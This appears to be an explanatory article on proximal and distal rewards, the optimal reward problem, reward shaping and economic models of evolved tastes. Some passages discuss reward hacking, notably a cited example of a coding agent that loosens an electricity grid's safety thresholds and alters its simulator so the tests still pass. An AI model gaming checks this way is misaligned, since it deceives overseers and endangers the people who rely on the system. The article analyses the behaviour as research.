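# Proximal and distal rewards: why an agent's internal reward may need to differ from its designer's objective

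## What proximal and distal rewards are

The rewards a learning agent receives range from proximal to distal. A proximal reward is for an event close to the behaviour, such as a sweet taste, that matters only because it tends to lead to something else. A distal reward is for the end result or something near it, such as surviving offspring or a finished task. An engineer who builds a learning agent has to choose a point on this scale. In a looser sense, natural selection has set that point for every animal that learns. The choice matters because an agent learns to get whatever it is rewarded for, which may differ from what the designer wanted.

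### An animal that learns

Suppose a female rat must find food to raise her pups. In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning by trial and error, the rat is an *agent* and everything she deals with is her *environment*. At each moment she is in some situation, such as smelling grain behind a wall. She does something, and the situation changes. Her *policy* is what she tends to do in each situation. Her *reward function* is the rule that assigns a number, the reward, to each situation or action. She learns by changing her policy to get more reward over time.

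Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the total that the agent tries to increase is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The *value function* is the agent's learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation, which is to say its estimate of G. Reward and value can come apart. A gap in the wall pays the rat nothing, but once she has found grain behind it a few times she will value the gap highly.

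The pups matter to *fitness*, meaning reproductive success, which is the *designer's objective* if we treat evolution as the designer. The objective is whatever the designer counts as success, whether or not the agent gets any reward for it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a mathematical paper on which goals a reward can express, also distinguishes the designer, who has the goal, from the agent, which receives a learning signal. In that paper, the designer may observe things that the agent cannot.

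An agent's *internal reward* is its own reward function. If it rewards exactly what the designer counts, it is an *objective reward*, or in evolutionary work a fitness-based reward. For example, Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010) that if fitness is the number of children, a fitness-based reward is one unit at each birth and zero otherwise. An internal reward can also reward something else, such as sugar.

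### Where the reward comes from

Textbook diagrams show reward arriving from the environment. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, call this picture seriously misleading for animals. When a rat eats sugar, the sugar comes from the environment, but the signal that changes her behaviour arises inside her, for example in her dopamine system. Psychologists distinguish rewards, which are objects or events that an animal comes back for, from reward signals, which neurons produce. Strictly speaking, a reward function outputs a reward signal.

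Barto, Singh and Lewis point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that the same piece of food can produce a strong or weak reward signal depending on how full the animal is, so the signal cannot be a property of the food alone. Weber, Yee and colleagues (2025) argue in *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning* that the signal that keeps food rewarding arises during digestion, below awareness.

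This holds for distal rewards too. A reward for surviving pups cannot come from outside the rat. She would need senses that recognise surviving pups and circuits that turn that recognition into a signal. Natural selection cannot produce a reward that no circuit can compute, however well that reward would match fitness.

A *primary reward* is inborn, because of its past relevance to reproduction; the taste of sugar is the usual example. A *secondary reward* is one that the animal has learned to treat as rewarding because it predicts a primary one. The value function makes the gap in the wall a secondary reward. If the grain disappears for good, the gap stops being rewarding.

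The evidence suggests that curiosity is a primary reward, rather than a secondary one that animals learn because exploring has led to food. Barto and colleagues note that children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to connect exploring with anything else. Singh and colleagues add that a secondary reward fades unless the animal keeps meeting the primary reward it predicts, whereas the chance to explore stays attractive without any such pairing. They therefore count curiosity as primary. This means that a primary reward need not be directly useful, and that an inborn reward can sit anywhere on the scale from proximal to distal. A designer has to choose the inborn rewards, and the learned ones follow from them and from the animal's experience.

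### The scale and its costs

Four possible inborn rewards for the rat, from the most proximal to the most distal, show what changes along the way.

| Rewarded event | When the reward comes | What the rat can work out for herself |
|---|---|---|
| Moving towards a food smell | At once, many times a day | How to follow a scent |
| Tasting sugar | As soon as she finds something sweet | Where sweet food is and how to reach it |
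| Being well fed | Some time after a meal | Which foods nourish her, sweet or not |
| Having surviving young | Weeks later, a few times in her life | Nearly everything, including when to leave food alone and guard the nest |

The rewards in the upper rows limit the rat to one way of reaching the objective. Suppose bland, fatty seeds appear nearby and would feed her pups better than fruit. A rat whose only reward is sugar will keep looking for fruit, but one whose reward is being well fed can learn to prefer the seeds. Proximal rewards therefore restrict *behavioural flexibility*, the ability to reach the objective by different means when the environment differs or changes. When the environment has changed so much that a reward no longer tracks fitness at all, the result is a *mismatch*.

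A closely related problem is *reward hacking*, where an agent earns high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may capture many and lose the game. Rewarding only wins solves this in chess because the rules define winning exactly, but few objectives are so easy to specify. In the model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the designer's true reward function is too complex to codify exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy, even though both functions score only outcomes and ignore how the agent reached them. Switching to a distal reward therefore stops an agent from exploiting rewards for intermediate steps, but it can still exploit a badly specified goal.

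The bottom row of the table has the opposite trouble. The reward comes too late and too rarely to teach the rat much. Discounting is part of the reason. Singh and colleagues set γ to 0.99 in their simulations, and at that setting a reward 1,000 steps away has about 1/23,000 of the weight of the same reward now. (The discount belongs to the agent's learning method. Their measure of fitness counts a meal the same whenever the agent eats it.)

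The way an agent learns its value function adds to the delay. In the simplest methods, the agent corrects its estimate for one situation using the reward it has just received and its estimate for the next situation. If every estimate starts at zero, the first success raises the value of only the last situation before the reward. The second success also raises the value of the situation before that. With a chain of 1,000 situations, the agent needs 1,000 successes before the first situation looks any better than its alternatives. More elaborate methods are faster, but a rat that raises a handful of litters provides very little data for any method. Luck also obscures which behavior works, since a predator may take the litter of a rat that foraged perfectly.

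Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that it seems much harder to evolve an agent that represents "passing on my genes" and aims at it than one that cares about bodily damage, sex, power and knowledge, since humans had no concept of genes until very recently. Carlsmith allows that this might be easier if evolution started from agents that were already cognitively sophisticated. The paper's engineering example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player has to take a long series of correct steps to find keys and leave a level. That objective is too difficult to train on directly, and it helps to give the agent an extra reward for finding things on the screen that it cannot predict well.

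How hard it is to learn from a distal reward depends on the agent. A *bounded agent* is one with limits on its lifetime, memory, foresight, perception or computing power. Singh and colleagues describe what would happen without such limits. Given a stable environment, enough time and a learning method guaranteed to find the best policy eventually, an agent with a simple fitness-based reward would come to maximise fitness. A real agent may die before it finds that policy. Even if it survives, its early mistakes lower its fitness, which depends on its whole life. On this view, a major function of inborn rewards for play and exploration is to make up for the agent's limits. If that is right, the best point on the scale between proximal and distal rewards varies with those limits. A long-lived animal with good foresight should be able to use a more distal reward than a short-lived one with poor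 foresight, even in the same environment.

### Words that invite confusion

The literature also uses "distal" for the distance between an activity and fitness, which can reverse the labels. Singh and colleagues write that activities such as play "bear only a distal relationship to evolutionary success". Childhood play is a long way from having descendants, and sex is nearer. The terms "proximal reward" and "distal reward", as defined above, describe the distance between the behaviour and the rewarded event. A reward for play comes during the play itself, so it is proximal, and it comes that early because play's relationship to fitness is distal. The 2009 paper by Singh and colleagues also has a sentence that fits the definitions used here, in which evolved reward functions "convert distal pressures on fitness into proximal pressures on immediate behavior".

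Biologists use a second pair of words, *proximate* and *ultimate*, to distinguish kinds of explanation, a distinction Ernst Mayr made famous in 1961. As Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) recount in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, a proximate cause is an immediate mechanical influence, such as the effect of day length on a hormone in a migrating bird's brain. An ultimate cause is historical and often refers to natural selection. For example, birds migrate because ancestors that did so reproduced more successfully, and this can be true alongside the hormonal explanation. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, describes a finer division that the ethologist Niko Tinbergen proposed in 1963. For the rat's liking for sugar, the proximate questions are how the taste produces a reward signal and how that mechanism develops in a young rat. The evolutionary questions are what the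 liking's evolutionary history is and how it has affected fitness.

These terms do not correspond to proximal and distal. If rats had an inborn reward for having offspring that survive, it would be as distal as a reward can be, but it would still be a proximate mechanism, made of nerve cells, with its own evolutionary explanation.

### Evolution as a designer

Evolution is a designer only by analogy. Unlike an engineer, who writes a reward function to serve a purpose and can rewrite the function when the agent goes wrong, evolution has no purpose. Mayr's example was a warbler that flew south from his New Hampshire porch one August night. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, an essay on natural purpose, takes him to mean that we can explain why the bird left without crediting it with any goal, least of all fitness.

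Researchers also disagree about whether evolution optimises anything. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) treats it as optimising a single objective, reproductive fitness, while the organisms it produces must balance many. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, object to equating adaptation with maximising fitness. Chance changes in gene frequency and periods of weak selection also shape organisms, and organisms often do well enough without doing as well as they could.

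The analogy can survive this objection because it requires only that animals differ in what they find rewarding, that their offspring inherit some of the difference, and that some animals leave more descendants than others. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the process as two loops. In the inner loop, an agent learns to maximise its reward during its life. In the outer loop, selection and mutation change the reward functions of the next generation. The paper calls a reward function "aligned with evolution" when maximising the reward also maximises fitness. But when agents evolve together, the behaviour of some affects the fitness of others, so the outer loop has no clear point at which to settle. Laland and colleagues give the example of the peacock's tail, which evolves through peahens' preferences while those preferences evolve in response to the tail. In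 such cases, what one animal finds rewarding is part of the selection on others. The fact that a reward evolved is therefore only weak evidence that it is the best one available.

### Who asked the question

*Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992, often cited as 1991) was an early attempt to determine how far, and in which direction, an agent's internal reward should depart from its designer's objective. The chapter simulated creatures that both evolved and learned. In 2009, Singh, Lewis and Barto gave the question a general form as the *optimal reward problem*, the problem of finding the internal reward under which a given agent does best by the designer's objective.

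The evidence since then comes from fields that seldom cite one another. Mathematicians have worked out when changing the reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and economists have modelled why evolution would make people want anything besides descendants. Computer scientists have searched through thousands of reward functions in small artificial worlds, or let the functions evolve. Experiments have separated taste from nourishment to test what animals find rewarding, and population records show how human reproduction responds when living conditions change. The newest evidence comes from language models, which developers can train with *outcome reward*, for the final result, or with *process reward*, for the intermediate steps.

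## Mathematical results on when reward and objective should differ

The optimal reward problem has an exact statement, which fixes what it means for one internal reward to be better than another. The formula that Singh and colleagues published in 2010 is, in slightly different letters,

r* = arg max 𝔼[W(h)] over all r in R, where M ~ P and h ~ ⟨L(r), M⟩

The symbols have these meanings:

- L is the learning agent, including its senses, memory, learning method and discount factor. L(r) is the same agent with the reward function r built in.
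- R is the set of reward functions that the designer can choose from.
- M is an environment, and P gives the probability of each environment that the agent might find itself in.
- h is a history, the full record of what the agent observes and does in its life. It comes from letting L(r) live in M, and two lives in the same environment can differ by luck.
- W(h) is the agent's fitness over that life, or whatever else the designer counts.
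- 𝔼 is the average over environments and over luck, and arg max picks out the r that makes this average highest.

In the rat example, the designer makes thousands of copies of the rat with a taste for sugar, puts each in a randomly drawn meadow, and averages the number of surviving young. The designer does the same for every other reward in R and keeps the one with the highest average. The rat never needs to know W. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) points out that P is only a convenience, since a distribution of environments is equivalent to a single environment that begins by selecting one of them at random.

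### Why the best reward cannot do worse

Let J(r) be the average fitness that the agent achieves with reward r. If the objective reward r_O is in R, then J(r*) ≥ J(r_O), because r* maximizes J over R. This proof holds for every agent, environment and objective.

The inequality establishes very little. The two sides are equal if the objective reward is itself the best member of R. The same argument works for any other reward in R, so it gives no particular reason to depart from the objective. To show that a different reward is better, a designer has to find an agent and an environment in which it scores strictly higher than the objective reward.

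The inequality doesn't apply if r_O is not in R, which can also happen. An animal may have no circuit that computes r_O, and some goals have no step-by-step reward at all. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* proves that a goal has such a reward exactly when the designer's preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility, such as transitivity (someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C). The fifth concerns delay, and requires that if the same event comes before two possible futures, it may weaken the preference between them only by a factor that depends on the event. A goal such as "as much food as possible, provided that average risk stays under a limit" can violate the axioms.

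### Six kinds of agent

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argued that any gain from giving an agent a reward that differs from its designer's objective comes from the agent's limits. They treated an agent as a reward plus other settings, such as how fast it learns and how many steps ahead it plans. They compared six agents, judging each by the designer's objective.

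| | Settings the designer happens to use | Best settings the designer can afford | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective reward | A, the conventional agent | B | C |
| Best internal reward | D | E, the boundedly optimal agent | F, the unbounded agent |

Moving right or down the table gives the designer more options, so performance cannot fall, for the same reason that J(r*) cannot fall below J(r_O). Either B or D may perform better, since better settings may help more or less than a better reward. The paper's main conjecture is that E does strictly better than B in many environments. If so, a designer who cannot use a better agent can recover some of the lost performance by changing the current agent's reward.

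Sorg and colleagues also conjectured that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a different reward. In the paper, this appears as a claim that E and F perform equally well, but the reason given, that unbounded agents can maximise the objective reward as it stands, applies to C and F. If E and F were always equal, the right reward would make up for every limit. But in one of the paper's foraging experiments, an agent that could not see its food did much worse than an unbounded one, even with the best reward the search found. Sorg later stated the version for C and F as a fact. It follows from the definitions, because "without limits" means that the designer can choose any rule for turning histories into actions, so C already has the best possible behaviour and no other reward can improve it.

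This sense of "unbounded" is so demanding that an agent still counts as bounded if it would eventually find the best policy but wastes half its life first. Almost every real agent could therefore gain from a different reward, but being bounded does not guarantee a gain. An agent that plans zero steps ahead acts at random whatever its reward, so changing the reward does not help it.

The comparison also leaves out the computation needed to find a good reward. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) define weak mitigation as the case where some reward does better than the objective, however much computation it takes to find. Strong mitigation requires that a designer with a fixed amount of computation do better by using part of it to search for a reward than by using all of it to plan with the objective. Bratman and colleagues achieved this in some small artificial worlds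 and in the board game Othello. They add that weak mitigation can be enough in practice if the designer uses the same reward for a long time, because the computation used in the search is then spread over that time. Inborn rewards plausibly meet this condition, since many generations inherit them.

### Extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

A designer can sometimes help a limited agent without changing what it should ultimately do. The standard method is *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer attaches a number Φ(s), the potential, to each situation s. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its usual reward plus a bonus

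b(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's discount factor. Roughly, the agent gains by moving to a situation with a higher potential and loses by moving to one with a lower potential.

Suppose the agent passes through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its first bonus is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). Its second, after discounting, is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). When we add them, the two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. The same happens at every later step, so the sum collapses like a telescope, and after n steps the bonuses add up to

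γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the agent runs forever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions. Every policy's total from s₀ changes by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Any change to the reward that is neither potential-based nor the rescaling familiar from utility theory can make an inferior policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The paper traces some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that are not potential-based. A likely example is the simulated bicycle, described by Sorg, that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998. It received a bonus for travelling towards its goal, and it rode in circles unless it was also penalized for travelling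 away. With a potential-based bonus and no discounting, the bonuses over a full circle would sum to zero.

### A corridor with food at the end

An agent moves along a row of five cells. Entering cell 5 gives it food worth 1 and ends the run. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent plans one step ahead. In cell 2, the objective reward is zero for a move in either direction, so the agent picks a direction at random.

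The true value of a cell is the discounted reward from walking straight to the food. That is 1 for cell 4, 0.9 for cell 3, 0.81 for cell 2 and 0.729 for cell 1. Cell 5 has value 0, because nothing happens after the agent enters it. If the designer uses these values as potentials, the two moves from cell 2 score

- right: 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0
- left: 0 + 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 ≈ −0.154

and the planner goes right. In every cell of this corridor the correct move scores exactly 0 and a mistake scores less. The agent still has only the distant food to gain in the long run, but it now gets useful information at every step.

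A planner that looks d steps ahead adds up the rewards along each possible path to its last situation, s_d. With shaping, the total for a path is the objective reward along the way, plus γᵈΦ(s_d), minus Φ(s₀). Φ(s₀) is the same for every path, so it cannot affect the choice. Shaping therefore has the same effect as adding a value for the last situation on each path. Claude Shannon proposed this for chess in 1950, with the program looking a few moves ahead and then scoring the position it reaches. Computer scientists call such a score a *leaf-evaluation heuristic*, because the last situations are the leaves of the tree of possible paths. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, proves the equivalence in both directions.

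For a planner with a short horizon, γᵈΦ(s_d) does not shrink to zero, so shaping can help the planner but bad potentials can harm it. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives cell 1 a potential of 1 and cells 2, 3 and 4 a potential of 0.5. From cell 2, moving left scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4 and moving right scores 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05. The planner walks to cell 1 and stays there, pushing against the wall, because pushing scores −0.1 and leaving would score −0.55. A planner with unlimited foresight would still walk to the food. The guarantee about best policies therefore applies to the agents that need help least. The potentials that worked perfectly were also the solution to the problem, so a designer who already knows them leaves the agent little to work out.

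Shaping does something similar for agents that learn a value function. Sorg reports a result by Wiewiora (2003) that, for a large class of these agents, a potential-based bonus produces the same behaviour as a particular choice of initial value estimates. Shaping these agents therefore amounts to giving them some knowledge in advance.

### What shaping cannot repair

Some limits come from what the agent can perceive and remember, however far ahead it plans. For example, suppose a junction has one feeding place a step to the left and another a step to the right. Food lies at one of them, and after each meal it reappears at the other. The agent knows its own position, but it cannot see the food from the junction and does not remember where it last ate. The junction therefore always looks the same to it, and fixed potentials rank left and right the same way on every visit. If the left side has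 the higher potential, the agent goes left every time, eats at most once and then starves. If the potentials are equal, it chooses at random and eats on half of its trips.

A reward that depends on the past can solve this. Sorg and colleagues used a bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that situation. Suppose the agent went right from the junction two steps ago and left four steps ago. Going right again earns 0.5 and left earns 0.75, so it goes left. It alternates from then on and finds food on every trip after at most one miss. The reward function supplies a memory that the agent's planning lacks. The bonus also changes the agent's goal, because it rewards actions the agent has not taken recently, whether or not they lead to food.

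The leaf-evaluation paper proves in general that freely chosen rewards can do things that shaping cannot. For example, two routes might lead from s₁ to s₃, one through s₂ and one through s₄, with no objective reward on either. Shaping adds γ²Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₁) to both routes, whatever the potentials are, so it cannot favour either. An ordinary reward function can favour the first route by rewarding arrival at s₂. Every leaf evaluation has an equivalent reward, but some rewards have no equivalent leaf evaluation, so reward design strictly subsumes leaf evaluation.

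Whether the extra freedom helps depends on the planner's faults. If a planner examines every possible future up to its horizon, and its only fault is stopping there, true values at the leaves correct the fault completely and no reward can do better. The one-step planner in the corridor is an example. Most practical planners cannot examine every future, so they sample a few. An action can then look good by luck, and a planner that picks the action with the highest noisy estimate tends to pick a lucky one. These errors arise all along the path, and a score on the last situation does little to correct them.

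Sorg and colleagues tested this on five-by-five grid mazes with eight pits each. One move in five slipped sideways, and falling into a pit sent the agent back to the start. The planner sampled only two possible results of each action. An automatic search gradually adjusted either a general reward or a set of leaf values. The general rewards did better than the leaf values at every planning depth and came close to the best possible behaviour. With true values at the leaves, agents that looked three steps ahead did worse than agents that looked one step ahead, because deeper plans left more room for sampling errors. The general rewards include all the potential-based ones, so a perfect search over them could not have done worse. The experiment showed that they can do clearly better and that an ordinary search can find them.

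### Capable agents and imperfect proxies

These results all assume that the designer can score an agent's life correctly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* drops that assumption. Its agent has only a proxy for the designer's true reward, but it knows its environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The question is how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain for maximizing it to be safe.

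The paper defines safety relative to two kinds of ignorance. In the first, a policy is chosen without any information. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network usually falls over and does little harm. The paper calls the best expected true reward from such a policy the contemporary value. In the second, a very capable agent maximises a reward function unrelated to the true one. It would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal, which the paper assumes is much worse than the first case. A catastrophe is any performance below a threshold v between the two.

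The main theorem needs two further assumptions. The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning how good one outcome is tells the designer nothing about any other. And which outcomes the agent can bring about is unrelated to how good they are. Under these conditions, a proxy that avoids catastrophe must carry at least

D(v, ε) / p

bits of information about the true reward. Here ε is the average true reward from capably pursuing an unrelated goal, plus half its standard deviation. D(v, ε) = v log₂(v/ε) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − ε)), which grows as ε gets smaller. The number p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over environments, for whichever outcome has the highest such chance.

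The factor of 1/p appears because the designer fixes the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes are possible. Singling out one safe outcome doesn't help if the agent probably cannot reach it, so the proxy has to rank about 1/p safe outcomes above the dangerous ones as fallbacks.

How alarming this is depends on the numbers. With v = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and p equal to one in a million, the bound is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is not much data. For an AI agent that maintains a company's software, the paper suggests that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But for D to reach even one terabyte with v = 0.5, ε would have to be around 2^(−16 trillion). The paper argues informally that ε is close to zero, but the theorem does not show that it is that close.

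The independence assumption is also hard to accept because human values are structured. Someone who learns that one outcome is bad because people die in it has learned something about many others. The paper acknowledges this limitation and proves a second version of the result, in which similar outcomes form known groups and share one reward. If the environment is deterministic and all outcomes in a group are equally attainable, p stays the same and so does not shrink the bound further. This version still assumes that one group's reward gives no information about another's, and the paper leaves richer generalisation to future work.

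The mechanism is plausible even if the size of the bound is uncertain. The paper's example is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. The proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. The outage count falls, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. A less skilled agent could not have done this, since it would struggle to get any code change accepted.

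Another theorem, called Goldilocks' Law in the paper, concerns weaker agents. Suppose the agent maximises proxy reward minus a penalty for straying from the best uninformed policies, some of which may turn out better than others. Then, however few bits the designer can communicate, there is a combination of proxy and penalty strength that gives a result above the contemporary value. Developers already limit agents in similar ways, by stopping training early or by keeping a language model close to its state before reinforcement learning. The theorem proves that a suitable penalty exists but does not show how to find it. The paper also suggests updating the proxy while the agent acts, which its model does not allow.

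### One bonus and three levels of foresight

Together, these results suggest that a reward that differs from the designer's objective is useful when the agent is limited but becomes dangerous as the agent grows more capable. The corridor shows how far this is true. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.3 whenever the agent enters cell 3, as a landmark on the way to the food. This bonus does not come from a potential. The table gives the average number of steps from cell 2 to the food for a planner that replans at every step, chooses at random between equally good moves, and stays in place if it walks into the wall.

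| Steps the planner sees ahead | Objective reward only | With true values as potentials | With 0.3 for entering cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 or more | 3 | 3 | It never eats |

The landmark more than halves the time taken by a planner that looks one step ahead, and it makes a planner that looks two steps ahead perfect. But it stops a planner that looks three steps ahead from ever eating. In cell 4, this planner can eat at once for a reward of 1, or it can step back to cell 3, return to cell 4 and then eat, for 0.3 + 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.11. It therefore steps back, and it makes the same choice every time it returns to cell 4.

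The potentials also differ from the objective reward, but they do no harm however far ahead the agent plans. The danger therefore comes from rewards that change which policy is best in the long run. A more capable agent will find the policy that exploits such a reward, which a limited agent may never find.

The two bodies of theory also differ in what the designer can do. In the optimal reward problem, the designer uses the true objective to score every candidate reward by what happens over the agent's lifetime, so a reward that leads to disaster scores worse than the others. The designer should then give an unlimited agent the objective itself as its reward. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the designer does no such scoring, and even a capable agent has only a proxy for the objective.

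Evolution is closer to the first case, since selection acts on actual descendants and needs no description of fitness. But it has tested rewards only in past environments, on animals with the abilities of their time. The inequality J(r*) ≥ J(r_O) holds for one agent L and one distribution P. If a lineage gains foresight or its surroundings change, the reward that was best before may now do worse than the objective reward.

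## Economic models of why evolution rewards more than offspring

An agent without limits needs no reward except the objective, so several economists have tried to work out which limits led animals to enjoy food and warmth. Economists describe people as maximising *utility*, a number that represents how much they value an outcome, and usually take their tastes as given. If natural selection shaped those tastes, it is odd that they include anything besides offspring, because people could value food purely as a means, as they value money. Yet people readily give up expected offspring to consume more of other things, as Rayo and Robson (2012) point out in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*.

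The economists' models adapt the *principal-agent problem*, in which the owner of a firm (the principal) employs a manager (the agent) who knows more about the daily business. The owner therefore leaves the decisions to the manager and designs a contract that pays the manager for profitable ones. In the evolutionary version, natural selection replaces the owner, an animal replaces the manager, and inborn tastes replace the contract. These tastes can carry information from past generations that nobody could explain to the animal. This is again the optimal reward problem, with agents simple enough that economists can derive the best reward mathematically.

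### Too few offspring to learn from

Suppose an animal must repeatedly choose between two unfamiliar feeding grounds. It could count the offspring it produces while using each one and settle on the better. Robson (2001) argues in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* that such an animal will sometimes settle on the wrong one, because it has too few offspring in its lifetime to tell which is better.

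A short calculation gives an idea of the problem. Suppose one diet yields 4 offspring per lifetime on average and another yields 4.4, with luck spreading the actual numbers in a Poisson distribution, where the variance equals the mean. A researcher who wanted an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a test at the 5% level, would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (4 + 4.4) / 0.4² ≈ 410

lifetimes on each diet. An animal that could somehow live one life on each and pick the diet that gave it more offspring would be right about 55% of the time. But if some animals inherit a liking for the better diet and others for the worse, the first group has 10% more offspring per generation and outgrows the second more than a hundredfold in 50 generations.

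Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an even smaller example. Option A gives two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, and option B gives two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An animal tries each option once, commits to whichever gave more offspring, and chooses at random if they tie. It commits to B a third of the time. After committing, animals that learn this way average about 1.56 offspring, against 1.67 for animals born with a preference for A. That difference is enough to double the number of animals born preferring A relative to the learners in ten generations.

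Robson's solution is to reward consumption. Each feeding ground gives the animal some rate of consumption, and each rate of consumption leads, on average, to some rate of producing offspring. If the inborn reward for eating at a given rate matches the offspring that this rate has produced in the past, the animal learns something from every meal about which ground is better. In a companion article, *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) shows that with the right reward for consumption, a simple rule of thumb that uses no beliefs about probabilities achieves the best possible result, whatever the two grounds offer. The article also proves that, conversely, any rule that always achieves this result must behave as if it contained that same reward.

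Real animals can learn well from frequent rewards. Robson cites a 1978 experiment in which great tits chose between two options with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some immediate reward to learn more about the options, and came within 5% of the theoretical maximum reward.

Robson also compares inborn tastes to the scores that the chess computer Deep Blue gave to pieces and positions, which it used to evaluate the board where its search stopped. A programmer could estimate such scores from many complete games, and tastes are similarly based on the lives of ancestors.

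The small-sample argument explains why selection fixes some things and leaves others to the animal. In another of Robson and Robalino's models, an animal divides its time between several foods and can look for each in several places. How the mix of foods affects offspring stays the same for many generations, so selection can shape the animal's tastes to match. The places where each food is plentiful change too quickly for selection to track, but the animal can see them. It therefore does best with an inborn taste for the right mix and the freedom to choose where to look.

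The argument is convincing as far as it goes, but it supports frequent reward, which need not be very proximal. An animal is well fed or hungry many times in its life, so a reward for being well fed would also overcome the problem that births are rare. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects more broadly that Robson's evolutionary scenarios leave out relevant ideas from other evolutionary theorising, and that taking those ideas seriously gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

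In Robson's model, the utility of food is the rate of offspring it leads to. Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, warns against equating utility with fitness. Fitness always concerns having offspring, but utility can stand for pleasure, moral commitment or just a ranking of options, and often can't be compared between people. In a species with culture, preferences for what is popular or entertaining can also spread even if they reduce reproduction. Robson's argument therefore requires utility to be a quantity in the brain that drives choices, rather than just a description of them. Robson and Robalino defend that view with evidence from neuroscience.

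### Tastes that correct bad judgement

An animal might also have plenty of information and misread it. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) study this case in *Information, evolution and utility*. In their model, an animal decides once whether to accept or reject an option, such as eating some food with a rival nearby. It succeeds (say, by surviving to reproduce) with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. It gets a noisy signal about each probability and uses the same rule to turn both signals into estimates.

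Success gives the animal a utility of 1 and failure gives 0. Accepting gives it an extra y, whatever happens afterwards. With y = 0 the animal cares only about success, which makes its reward the objective reward. With y above zero it also likes eating for its own sake. Let δ be its estimate of p minus its estimate of q, which is how much it thinks accepting will improve its chances. Accepting is worth y plus the estimate of p, and rejecting is worth the estimate of q, so the animal accepts when

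y + δ > 0

It would do best to accept whenever the true difference, p − q, is above zero. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that the true difference tends to be larger, or at least no smaller, when the estimate is larger. They then show that the best y satisfies

𝔼[p − q | δ = −y] = 0

The left side is the average true difference on the occasions when the animal is exactly undecided. If that average is positive, the animal is turning down some options it should take, and a slightly stronger taste would help. If it is negative, a weaker taste would help. At the best y, the average is zero.

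Caring only about success is therefore best when options that look equally good to the animal really are equally good on average. This is always true if the animal processes its information flawlessly. It can also be true of a flawed animal if its errors happen to cancel out when the options look equally good, but almost any change in its circumstances would stop them from cancelling out.

One of their examples shows how much a taste can make up for poor judgement. The chance of success after rejecting is always 1/3, but the animal's impression of it is random, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance after accepting is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the animal sees it exactly. If the animal cares only about success, it succeeds 50% of the time, the same as if it accepted everything. The best taste, y = 1/3, raises this to about 52.5%. An animal that knew both chances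 would succeed 55.6% of the time. The taste therefore recovers four ninths of the successes lost to poor judgement, without improving the judgement.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can shape an animal's tastes much more easily than it can improve the animal's judgement. If some animals like carrots a little more than others, selection can favour those whose liking leads to the most offspring, however complicated the route from carrots to offspring. To get the same result through understanding, a brain would need inborn knowledge of vitamin A and all its effects. Their model takes this difficulty to an extreme by allowing only one rule for all signals. They admit that this restriction is unrealistic, and that without it the best design would be an animal that reasons perfectly and wants only reproductive success.

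### Whether tastes track fitness

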